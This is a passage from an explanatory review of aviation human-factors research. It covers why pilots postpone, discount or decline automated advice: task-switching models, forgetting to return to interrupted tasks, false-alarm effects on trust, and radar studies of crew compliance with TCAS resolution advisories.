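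When people switch tasks also matters. In *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg examined when 27 participants left a difficult version of the joystick task. Those who did better on a separate test of ignoring distracting arrows tended to leave when the marker was steady and close to the target. The others left about as often when it was drifting away as when it was steady and close. A captain who puts off reading a recommendation until a calm moment may therefore be managing the workload skillfully.

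### The robotic arm study

STOM's best result comes from a NASA-funded experiment on two simulated astronaut jobs. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested more than 50 engineering and psychology students. One job was to move a robotic arm with an imaginary astronaut on the end, either by hand or by supervising an autopilot. The other was to monitor a spacecraft's life-support system and repair its faults. The students had to stop the arm before giving the life-support system more than a glance, so they could not fully do both jobs at once.

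For six trials, a decision aid diagnosed each fault and advised on the repair. On the seventh it gave no help, and nobody had warned the students that this could happen. The researchers compared the last two trials, before and during the fault, with the arm under manual or automatic control, which made eight conditions. A head tracker recorded how the students divided their attention in each.

The students also rated each job for interest, salience and difficulty, with lower numbers meaning a more attractive task. When the arm was on autopilot and there was a fault to repair, the ratings of the life-support job added up to 7.2 with the aid and 6.3 without it, while the arm's total was 10.0 in both cases. The gap between the jobs was therefore 2.8 with the aid and 3.7 without it, and the students spent 73 percent of their time looking at the life-support screen with the aid and 83 percent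 without it. Across all eight conditions, the gap accounted for 96 percent of the variation in attention.

That figure overstates how well the model predicts attention, because the researchers adjusted the formula after seeing the data. They left out priority, which had made the fit worse in some versions. They also counted difficulty as an attraction instead of a deterrent, since the harder job had received more attention in every comparison. Some ratings were estimates of how much harder the repair became without the aid, inferred from an earlier workload analysis. The result shows that a few attributes can describe how people divided their attention across eight averages, which is easier than forecasting it. The students also had only two jobs, so they never had to choose between waiting tasks, as a busy pilot must when a diversion recommendation is one of several.

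### Does importance count?

Pilots learn to rank tasks by importance, so it is surprising that priority is such a poor predictor of task switching. In the 2014 experiment, priority affected only whether people also stayed longer on a harder task. The 2016 paper found no effect. Zabala told some of the students to put the joystick task first. They rated it as more important than the other students did, but switched to it and away from it no more or less often. The groups had also rated it differently before receiving any instructions, which weakens the comparison. Zabala describes a 2017 experiment by Gutzwiller and Sitzman that kept difficulty constant and stressed priority in the instructions, again without effect. Researchers call this lack of effect priority neglect.

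The robotic arm study could hardly have found an effect of priority, because every student was told that the two jobs were equally important. Wickens and colleagues suggest a more general reason, which is that people experience a task's difficulty, interest and salience while they work, but hear about its priority only beforehand and get no reminder.

If that is right, priority should affect people's choices more when something reminds them of it, and several studies suggest that it does. Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, tested 48 people, about 23 percent of them with flying experience, on an open-source version of the battery. Participants were to put the joystick task first in simulated storms and treat all tasks equally in good weather. After each trial they saw a score and a short reminder of the priorities. In storms they steered more accurately and did worse on the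 radio and the gauges. However, the score also directly rewarded them for switching less in storms, so the result may not be due to the reminders alone. *Effects of Visual Cues and Task Prioritization on Recovering from Multiple Interruptions*, a thesis, found that people more often returned to important tasks first when each task carried a priority rating, though they also reported more effort.

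Valéry (2019) cites further studies in which a task's importance affected how people divided their effort, especially when they were tired or the work was hard. In one study using a simulated flight, people spent a larger share of their time on high-priority tasks as the difficulty rose. Similarly, in Iani and Wickens's storm experiment, trained pilots with the tunnel display flew less accurately just after a severe storm turned, but not after a moderate one did. They seem to have given up some precision to deal with the more important problem.

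Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017), in *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, list six uncertainties that their work on the model uncovered. A later paper, *Effects of Task Priority and Difficulty in Multitasking Across Screens* (2026), examines how priority and difficulty combine when an operator supervises tasks on several displays. A pilot with flight instruments in front and a tablet to one side has a similar setup.

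Designers of a diversion tool are safest assuming that a busy pilot will not work out how urgent a message is. A line such as "decide within five minutes" would show the urgency on the screen, where the message could compete with the radio for the pilot's attention.

### Forgetting to come back

Postponing a task does no harm if the pilot returns to it in time. This depends on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later when nothing prompts it. Dismukes (2006), in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, uses observations of airline cockpits, accident reports and a laboratory experiment to show how often this fails. In a sample of incident reports from airline pilots, 75 clearly described a memory lapse, and in 74 of those the pilot had forgotten to do something rather than forgotten a piece of information.

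Between 1987 and 2001, investigators blamed crew error at least in part for 27 major airline accidents in the United States. A forgotten routine step was central to five of them. One happened at LaGuardia Airport in New York in March 1994. The crew forgot to turn on the heating for the pitot tubes, the probes that supply the airspeed indicators, though they had done it on thousands of earlier flights. The indicators gave strange readings in the cold, wet weather, and the pilots abandoned the takeoff at high speed. The aircraft ran off the runway.

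A diversion recommendation is easier to forget than a habitual step like the one the LaGuardia crew forgot. Each step in a routine normally prompts the next. Dismukes gives the example of a crew that usually sets the flaps before taxiing but waits because slush on the taxiway might freeze on them. The crew then loses the usual prompt and has to rely on memory. A crew that puts off a recommendation never had such a prompt, because no checklist includes an item for returning to a message on a tablet.

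Dodhia and Dismukes tested how people forget to return to interrupted work. Participants answered blocks of questions like those in a college entrance exam. Now and then, a different block suddenly replaced the one they were working on. After finishing the new block, they were supposed to press a key to return to the old one. In the basic version of the experiment, they did so less than half the time.

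| Change to the interruption | Returned to the interrupted block |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Four-second reminder at the start | 65% |
| Four-second blank screen at the start | 65% |
| Pause of 8 to 12 seconds at the end, with a countdown | 88% |
| "End of interruption" message at the end | 90% |

The blank screen worked as well as the written reminder, so people seem to need a moment to register what task they are leaving. Help at the end of the interruption worked even better, because without it people started the next task before they remembered the old one. The best time to prompt the captain again would be just after the radio exchange.

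The thesis on multiple interruptions gives a reason to be cautious about visual reminders. Its participants unexpectedly made the most errors when a visual cue was present.

### Students and trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students with a few minutes or hours of practice. Airline pilots have rules about which task comes first, procedures that prompt the next step, and a colleague who can take over a task or ask what happened to it. STOM models one person choosing between tasks alone. In a crew, the captain could hand the recommendation to the first officer if the autopilot were flying, or say aloud that they would look at it after the radio call.

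Training seems to matter. Iani and Wickens cite a study by Colvin in which importance strongly affected how pilots ordered their tasks, and a simulator experiment by Suroteguh and Funk in which people set priorities less well as the workload grew. *Cognitive control and mental workload in multitasking* (2024) shows a similar decline. People who combined a tracking task with a monitoring task mostly worked in a planned, "tactical" way. With four tasks at once, the most common pattern was "scrambled" control, in which a person hardly plans the next action.

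Both STOM and the rule to aviate first can explain why a pilot keeps flying and leaves the tablet unread, so the radio is a better test of the model. The rule puts navigating before communicating, so a pilot following it would make an urgent choice of airport before answering a routine call. STOM predicts that the pilot would favor the call, because it is louder and easier. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) also used the open-source battery, and found that as the load increased, accuracy fell on the joystick and fuel tasks but rose on the radio task. This is the reverse of the order pilots learn. Accident and incident reports show that crews sometimes depart from that order too, although these reports mostly cover flights on which something went wrong.

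Asking the crew soon afterwards could help show whether they postponed a recommendation or missed it. According to Dismukes, people who forget to do something can usually say what they had intended to do. A captain who put off the recommendation should therefore remember seeing it, unlike one who never noticed it.

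## The view that advice is discounted after false alarms

A captain may notice a recommendation, and clearly remember it later, but give it no thought because earlier messages from the same system were wrong or pointless. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in the early 1980s, and James Bliss and others have since measured it in the laboratory.

On this view, the captain in the bad-weather descent would glance at the tablet, recognize another diversion message and go back to the radio without checking which airport it proposed. The captain would be reacting to the system's past false alarms, not to this proposal. A louder chime would not help, and the messages would instead have to be right more often or show how likely each one was to be right.

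Most of the evidence concerns alerts, because an experimenter can define exactly when an alert is false. Recommendations have no such clear test, and the closest equivalent to a false alarm is a recommendation to divert when the crew would have done better to continue.

### Hits, misses and the alert threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of telling signals from background noise, gives an alerting system four possible outcomes.

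| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| System gives an alert | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of hazards that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that trigger one. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which can be far higher.

Two properties of the system determine these rates. Sensitivity is how well the system distinguishes hazards from safe cases, and it depends on the sensors and algorithms. The threshold is how much evidence the system needs to give an alert. If designers lower the threshold without improving sensitivity, the system misses fewer hazards but gives more false alarms.

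Designers usually set the alert threshold low because they expect a miss to do much more harm than a false alarm. A missed traffic alert can end in a collision, while a false one takes up a few seconds of a pilot's time.

Earlier warnings are also less accurate. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, points out that a system could be almost perfectly accurate if it waited until just before a collision, but the pilot would then have no time to steer clear. Wind, turbulence and the pilots' own maneuvers make earlier predictions less certain. A diversion recommendation depends on predictions further ahead than most alerts do, so it is more prone to error.

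### Why most alerts about a rare hazard are false

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The system detects 99 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of safe cases. Over 100,000 cases, this works out as follows:

- Of the 100 cases with a hazard, 99 trigger an alert and one does not.
- Of the 99,900 safe cases, 999 trigger an alert.
- The crew therefore receives 1,098 alerts, of which 99 are true, or about 9 percent.

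This last figure is the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is true. The system classifies 99 percent of all cases correctly, yet ten out of eleven alerts are false. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since only one in nearly 99,000 cases without an alert involves a hazard.

Moving the threshold greatly changes these numbers. In the table, the system's sensitivity stays the same, and the evidence is assumed, as is standard, to follow two bell curves of equal width, one for hazards and one for safe cases.

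| Threshold | Hazards missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 5,903 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 1 | 999 | 9.0% |
| High | 5.9 | 100 | 48.5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low adds about 1,000 false alarms for each extra hazard detected. A designer may well accept that when the hazard is a midair collision. Even at the high threshold, more than half of the alerts are false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that real detectors, too, often give mostly false warnings, even when they are very sensitive and have very strict thresholds.

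Many of the alerts that air traffic controllers receive require no action. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, cite a 2008 estimate for American facilities. In the centers that handle cruising traffic, 62 percent of the alerts about converging aircraft and 91 percent of the low-altitude warnings required no action. At facilities near airports, the figures were 44 and 61 percent.

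These figures include nuisance alerts as well as false alarms. For example, two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways may briefly point at each other and trigger an alert, although both are about to turn away. The system worked as designed, but the controller may still count the alert as false. However, frequent needless alerts do not always produce distrust, and a field study of controllers found no cry-wolf effect.

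### When ignoring an alert pays

Whether a pilot should respond to an alert that is probably false depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the alert is true, C the cost of responding and L the loss that a response would avoid if the hazard were real. A pilot who responds pays C every time. A pilot who ignores the alert loses L only when it is true, so the average loss is p × L. Responding therefore pays if

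p × L > C, or p > C/L

Suppose L is 100 for the system whose alerts are true 9 percent of the time. For a pilot in quiet cruise, C might be 5, mostly in lost time. C/L is then 5 percent, which is below 9 percent, so the pilot should respond. During a busy approach, responding means leaving a checklist or the radio, which might raise C to 12. C/L is then 12 percent, which is above 9 percent, so the same pilot is right to ignore the same alert.

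By this calculation, pilots can reasonably ignore an alert only when the stakes are modest. If an alert has a 9 percent chance of being right, responding is worthwhile whenever the harm it could prevent is more than about 11 times the burden of responding, as it would be for almost any threat of a collision. The benefit of diverting to a slightly better runway may not meet that threshold.

A pilot can often check an alert before responding. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but counts as a loss of 3. A pilot who checks loses 3 every time, plus 12 for responding in the 9 percent of cases where the alert is true, for an average of about 4.1. That is less than the 12 lost by responding without checking or the 9 lost by ignoring the alert. But if workload raises the loss from checking to 8, the average becomes 9.1, and ignoring the alert is slightly better. Heavy workload can therefore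 make it reasonable to discount an alert that the same pilot would otherwise have checked.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People do not follow this rule closely. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 undergraduates with civilian cockpit alarms during a demanding mental and manual task. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true. The other 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or to none.

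Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true and a person answers a random 75 percent of them, that person makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Answering every alarm would raise that to 75 percent.

Averages can also make a group appear to be matching when few of its members are. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant with 256 participants. An alarm flagged faulty containers of product while the participants did mental arithmetic to order supplies. The share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 percent across groups. A right decision about an alarm earned as many points as a wrong one lost, so answering alarms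 gained points on average only if more than half of them were true.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. Those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them in the second half of the session, so they appeared to match their response rate to the share of true alarms. But of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Of the 21 students whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time, 16 answered nearly all of them.

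In the second experiment, a different group of 80 students could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, most students checked them, and none ignored more than 90 percent. But checking reduced the number of supply orders they completed. Where half or more of the alarms were false, students completed about 61 orders in each half of the session, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

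In the third experiment, making the check take 14 seconds had little effect. In the fourth, adding another task brought back the cry-wolf effect. When only 10 percent of alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90 percent. When 30 percent were true, checking was still the most common response. The results fit the idea that a heavy workload makes people stop checking, but only when alarms are very unreliable.

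Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when they cannot check it and a miss would be disastrous. Airline crews are under this requirement for TCAS, although pilots still regard some of its resolution advisories as nuisances. A diversion tool leaves the decision to the crew, so its designers can only make its messages more accurate or easier to check.

Pilots may also distrust the tool because of errors made by other equipment. Ruskin and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which people worked with as many as eight automated aids. When one aid made errors, people soon began to lose trust in the others, even though these were perfectly reliable. A captain tired of false alarms from one system might therefore discount advice from a tablet that has always been right.

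### Compliance, reliance and the drone experiment

In 2001, the researcher Joachim Meyer proposed a model in which false alarms and misses affect people differently. After a false alarm, operators learn that an alert may mean nothing, so their compliance with later alerts should fall. After a miss, they learn that silence may hide a hazard, so their reliance on silence should fall. Operators who rely less on the system have to watch the instruments, which leaves less attention for other tasks.

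In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested the model on 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone through ten mission legs, the first for practice. They navigated to targets and reported on them, searched a camera picture for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds unless the pilot detected it sooner.

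One group had no help with the gauges. Another had an audible alert that was always right. The other two had alerts that were 60 percent reliable. One of these gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew whether to expect mainly false alarms or mainly misses, but not how many.

| Measure | No aid | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
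|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure under high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges under high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Looking time spent on the gauges under low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time spent on the camera picture under low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
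| Ground objects detected under low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When pilots had little else to do, every group detected every failure. Under high workload, the group with false alarms detected fewer than half. As the model predicts for compliance, these pilots were slower to respond to alerts, taking 16 seconds to look at the gauges. Pilots whose system mostly missed failures looked after four seconds, as fast as those with a perfect aid. The pilots with false alarms also seem to have double-checked the gauges before reporting a failure, since they took about seven seconds to report it after looking, whereas pilots with a perfect aid reported it almost at once.

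That last comparison is approximate. The unaided group's time to first look is longer than its time to report, so the two measures cannot cover exactly the same failures.

The results also supported the model's prediction for reliance, though less strongly. Pilots whose system missed failures spent the most time watching the gauges, even more than pilots with no aid, and the least time watching the camera picture. They also found the fewest ground objects, but the difference among the groups was only marginally significant.

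A few errors produced these effects, though the warning to expect false alarms probably contributed. The eye movements also help distinguish discounting from failing to notice. Pilots in the other groups responded to the alert sounds within seconds, so poor audibility cannot explain the 16-second delay. Some of the pilots may have stopped listening for the alerts, and some may have heard them and carried on with the camera, but eye tracking cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

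### How cleanly the two effects separate

The drone experiment had already suggested that false alarms also reduce reliance. Pilots in the false-alarm group could expect an alert for nearly every failure, yet they watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid. The alerts did not save them a significant amount of attention compared with having no aid.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a stricter test with 32 undergraduates. The students kept a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group's alert gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while another's missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. A third group had a perfect alert, and a fourth had none.

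The false-alarm system never missed a failure, so students using it had no reason to watch the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet they steered worse than the perfect-alert group even on trials with no alerts, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Students whose system missed failures responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the perfect-alert group, while the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds.

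The students with false alarms agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts and 35 percent of the false ones, so they showed their distrust mainly by checking slowly and carefully. Even so, they distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students who had no alert. This fits a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which treated the person and the alarm as a combined detector and found that the combination outperforms the person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare.

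Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may discover a miss late or never. False alarms may therefore lower their opinion of the whole system. Alerts also interrupted steering more often in the false-alarm group, though these interruptions cannot directly explain the poor steering on trials without an alert.

An experiment closer to the cockpit gives a more favorable view of false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on course to pass too close. For 12 pilots, the alert system produced as many false alarms as misses. For another 12, a lower alert threshold produced four false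 alarms for every miss. Both systems were wrong about a quarter of the time.

The pilots who received more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their average steering error was 245, compared with 274 for the other group. They also distinguished real conflicts from harmless traffic much more accurately, with a sensitivity score of 3.38 compared with 1.89. They responded about a second later, but only when the steering was easy. The delay may even have helped by giving the aircraft's paths time to become clearer. Still, Wickens and Colcombe consider the size of the improvement partly unexplained.

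With a simple two-level alert, the lower threshold increased both compliance and reliance, whereas Meyer's model predicts lower compliance. The alerts in this group were slightly more sensitive, which may have contributed. About 70 percent of them were also true, compared with 9 percent in the worked example. The researchers warn against assuming that much lower thresholds would work as well for rare hazards.

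Other evidence is mixed. Colcombe ran four experiments on a cockpit traffic display for her dissertation and concluded that more false alarms made people worse at steering and at a memory task. She describes a driving experiment by Lee and colleagues in which early collision warnings, which tend to produce more false alarms, cut collisions by 80 percent compared with no warnings, a larger reduction than late warnings achieved. Lee and colleagues did not report how well the drivers kept in lane while responding.

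Manzey and colleagues found little sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, participants trusted the green "no alarm" light whenever at least 86 percent of green lights were correct, even if most red lights were false alarms. However, the researchers varied how common faulty containers were, which changed the accuracy of both lights together, so the experiments could not isolate the effect of each kind of error.

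Misses appear to affect mainly reliance, while false alarms can affect compliance, reliance or neither, depending on how frequent and noticeable they are and how easily people can check them. Raising the threshold at which a diversion tool sends messages might restore a crew's trust in them. But the crew might then assume that no message meant the destination was fine, even though the tool would be more likely to miss a reason to divert.

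### Graded alerts

A graded alert, or likelihood alert, shows how probable the hazard is, which can help people who would otherwise have to treat every alert the same way. Suppose the system in the worked example could sort its 1,098 alerts into 198 marked "likely," of which 80 were true, and 900 marked "possible," of which 19 were true. A "likely" alert would then be true 40 percent of the time and a "possible" one 2 percent.

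The busy pilot with a C/L of 12 percent had good reason to ignore every ungraded alert, and so would have missed all 99 hazards the system detected. With grades, the same pilot should answer the "likely" alerts and would catch 80 of those hazards. The system would detect no more hazards than before, but the pilot could tell which alerts had the strongest evidence.

In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues found that graded alerts improved people's responses to the alerted task while they were also doing a difficult steering task, and did not affect their steering. St. John and Manes later found that graded visual alerts helped people search a display more accurately, though their participants had no other task to do.

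Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from graded alerts, which they had expected to help their student pilots divide attention between steering and traffic. The alerts signaled a probable conflict with a red border on the traffic display or a voice saying "conflict," and a borderline one with an amber border or a voice saying "traffic." In the first experiment, pilots steered less accurately with graded alerts than with simple ones, mainly when the alerts were visual. Graded alerts sped up responses when the steering was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. In the second experiment, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with graded alerts when the steering was hard.

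The grades in these experiments added little information. In the first, 81 percent of the red alerts were true, compared with 78 percent of the simple alerts. In the second, the figures were 71 and 72 percent. Amber alerts were true about half the time, so the pilot had to use the traffic display to work out whether each one was true. Grades that separated strong evidence from weak more sharply might have worked better.

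Ruskin and colleagues suggest that showing controllers how confident the automation is could improve their trust in it. A diversion tool could indicate how confident it is with a label such as "strongly recommended." The label would have to be quick for a busy captain to read, and crews would have to learn from experience that strong recommendations were usually right.

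## The view that advice is declined for a reason

A crew can notice a message, have time for it and trust the system that sent it, and still decide against its advice. On this view, the captain in the bad-weather descent considered information the system lacked, such as how many other flights were heading for the same airport, and judged it better to continue. The designers would then have to give the system the missing information or have it show its reasoning.

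The best evidence on such refusals comes from TCAS, because aircraft transmit its resolution advisories to the ground and radar records how the aircraft then move. TCAS is also a demanding test of this explanation, because regulators expect crews to follow its instructions with few exceptions. If pilots overrule even those instructions, they will probably more readily overrule a suggestion about where to land.

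### How TCAS decides

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders, and recalculates the threat from each one every second. It gives two kinds of message. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to an aircraft that may become a threat, so they can look for it and get ready. A resolution advisory specifies how they should change or limit their vertical speed, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or by leveling off.

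Cleveland (2013), in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display*, describes two checks that an aircraft must fail before TCAS gives either message:

- **Horizontal.** The other aircraft is already too close, or will reach its closest point too soon. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left.
- **Vertical.** The difference in altitude is already too small, or the two aircraft will reach the same altitude too soon.

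The limits change with altitude, and pilots cannot see the calculation. Their display shows where the other aircraft is, while TCAS often reacts to how soon the two aircraft will be closest. An aircraft that looks far away can therefore trigger an advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. An aircraft in level flight then takes another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, about eight seconds after the advisory. After that it gains 25 feet of height every second, so a crew that spends four extra seconds checking the advisory loses about 100 feet of separation. Pilots who want to judge an advisory therefore have to do most of their thinking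 during the traffic advisory that comes before it.

### When a crew may refuse

American rules direct crews to follow resolution advisories, with two exceptions, according to *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017). A crew may decline if it believes that complying would endanger the flight, or if it has definitely seen the aircraft that caused the advisory and can stay safely clear of it.

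The international rule is stricter. In *TCAS Trouble*, an article for flight crews, Shieff (2020) summarizes it as requiring pilots to follow the advisory unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as high ground or a stall. Seeing the other aircraft would not be enough reason to ignore the advisory.

Pilots have long said that they decline advice on purpose. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 questionnaire in which pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7 percent of the maneuvers TCAS commanded. They explained that they sometimes had the other aircraft in sight or knew from the radio what it was going to do.

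Pritchett and Hansman divide a refusal into two steps, in which the pilot feels a need to check the instruction and then disagrees with it. A pilot may check because the system could fail, lacks information or serves different goals from the pilot's, or because the pilot trusts his or her own judgment more. Counting refusals probably underestimates how often pilots check, since a pilot who checks and then agrees looks the same to an observer as one who obeyed at once.

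### Correct advice that nobody needs

Many resolution advisories are nuisance alerts about aircraft that were never going to collide. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) covers 36,689 advisories from 2008 and 2009 in the busy airspace around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and Southern California. In about two thirds of these encounters, the aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically. This is the normal American spacing between an aircraft flying under instrument rules and one flying under visual rules, but TCAS treats anything under 600 feet as too close.

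Another 7 percent of the advisories involved aircraft that were leveling off 1,000 feet apart. Suppose a crew is 500 feet below its assigned altitude and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, while another aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet above that assigned altitude. If the first aircraft kept climbing at that rate, it would reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds. The crew intends to level off in about ten seconds, but TCAS has no information about that intention and may issue an advisory to level off.

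About three quarters of the advisories were probably linked to normal, safe spacing. Most of these required the crew only to reduce their vertical speed or leave it unchanged.

The crew in the example has information that TCAS lacks, just as some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' diversion study realized that Hanover would be filling up with other flights. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, because a crew that understands why an advisory is unnecessary can disregard it and still take the next one seriously.

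### What European radar shows

Drozdowski and Michalski, of the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data from the busy core of European airspace to measure how crews respond to resolution advisories (*What's Going On Up There?*, 2020). The data covered over nine million flight hours and included 1,022 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an advisory. There were 1,373 advisories in all, or roughly one for every 6,600 flight hours.

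They judged pilots' responses to the first advisory in each encounter if it lasted at least eight seconds. By that point, pilots had followed 38 percent of the advisories, responded too weakly to 24 percent, flown opposite to 34 percent and responded too strongly to 4 percent. Of the advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were following 55 percent at that point.

The finding that a third of crews flew the wrong way depends heavily on the scoring. About two thirds of the advisories told the crew to level off, often when the aircraft was climbing or descending fast. The original method used the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment and did not account for the vertical speed when the advisory began. It could count an aircraft as flying the wrong way because it was still climbing, even if the pilot had already slowed the climb.

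For a later edition, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for how fast a pilot and an aircraft can respond. For an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to level off, the method works as follows:

1. Allow the pilot five seconds to react, which leaves three seconds for the maneuver at the eight-second mark.
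2. Multiply those three seconds by the expected change in vertical speed, about 483 feet per minute each second. The result is 1,448 feet per minute.
3. Add a tolerance of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data.
4. Count the pilot as following the advisory if the climb has slowed to less than 952 feet per minute (2,100 − 1,448 + 300).

The second method counts a response as opposite only if the aircraft changed its vertical speed by more than 300 feet per minute in the wrong direction. It also separates weak responses from no response.

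| Response | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Almost all of the "opposite" responses disappear under the second method. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the original method counted too many of them, but would need recordings from the aircraft to be sure. The 2022 edition also corrected the totals to 1,084 encounters and 1,503 advisories, which changed the original percentages by at most one point. SKYbrary's summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, still relied on this study at its last update in March 2025.

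Many pilots who responded slowly to a level-off advisory may have been carrying out their own plan. Michalski and Drozdowski say it is a common view that pilots often wait to level off until they reach their assigned altitude. Some of the data fit this view. Of 66 pilots whose response to an instruction to stop descending was still too weak after eight seconds, 35 were following it properly four seconds later.

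Climb and descend advisories usually require a real change of plan, and crews followed about a third of them at best under either method. Under the second method, 63 crews had not responded to such an advisory after eight seconds. The advisory ended before 12 seconds for 22 of them. At 12 seconds, 36 of the other 41 had still not responded, four were moving the wrong way and one had begun a weak response. If these crews had only been delaying their response, more of them should have started by then, though four seconds is a short time to wait. They may have decided against the advisory or never taken it in.

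Radar cannot show why a pilot did not comply with an advisory. It also updates only about every four seconds, so the advisory may have begun several seconds before the radar picked it up. The software that processes the data smooths the aircraft's altitude and vertical speed, which can hide the start of a maneuver. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons for noncompliance and recommend a separate study of them.

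One popular explanation is that pilots ignore advisories at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Crews also failed to follow advisories at high altitude, which Michalski and Drozdowski take as evidence against this explanation. Their figures for climb advisories are less clear-cut. Under the original method, crews did the opposite of what the advisory said in 6 of 11 cases below about 3,000 feet, but in only 2 of 28 above 29,000 feet. This difference could arise because pilots at low altitude are looking out of the window, or because aircraft near the ground are often descending to land and need longer to start climbing.

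### Told to climb while landing

American data show more clearly how a crew's own plan affects its response. Londner and Moss analyzed 80,955 encounters recorded between 2008 and 2016, mostly near large airports, in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisories call for 1,500.

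| Encounters | Crew responded |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 45% |
| Aircraft had to reverse its vertical direction | 29% |
| Reversal, not on a parallel approach | 47% |
| Reversal on a parallel approach | 7% |

The low figure for reversals partly reflects how a response is defined. An aircraft already descending at 1,000 feet per minute counts as responding to a descend advisory even if its pilot does nothing, whereas an aircraft that must reverse direction counts only if its pilot acts. The last two rows avoid this problem because every aircraft in them had to change direction. Crews changed direction in 47 percent of encounters away from parallel approaches but in only 7 percent of those on parallel approaches.

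On a parallel approach, two aircraft descend side by side toward neighboring runways. Nearly all of the reversals there were instructions to climb, which would normally mean abandoning the landing. The pilots can often see the other aircraft, and TCAS often gives unnecessary advisories in this situation, so they have information that TCAS lacks and a reason to continue the landing. Crews are also busy during the approach, and some may have missed the advisory or responded late, but workload alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

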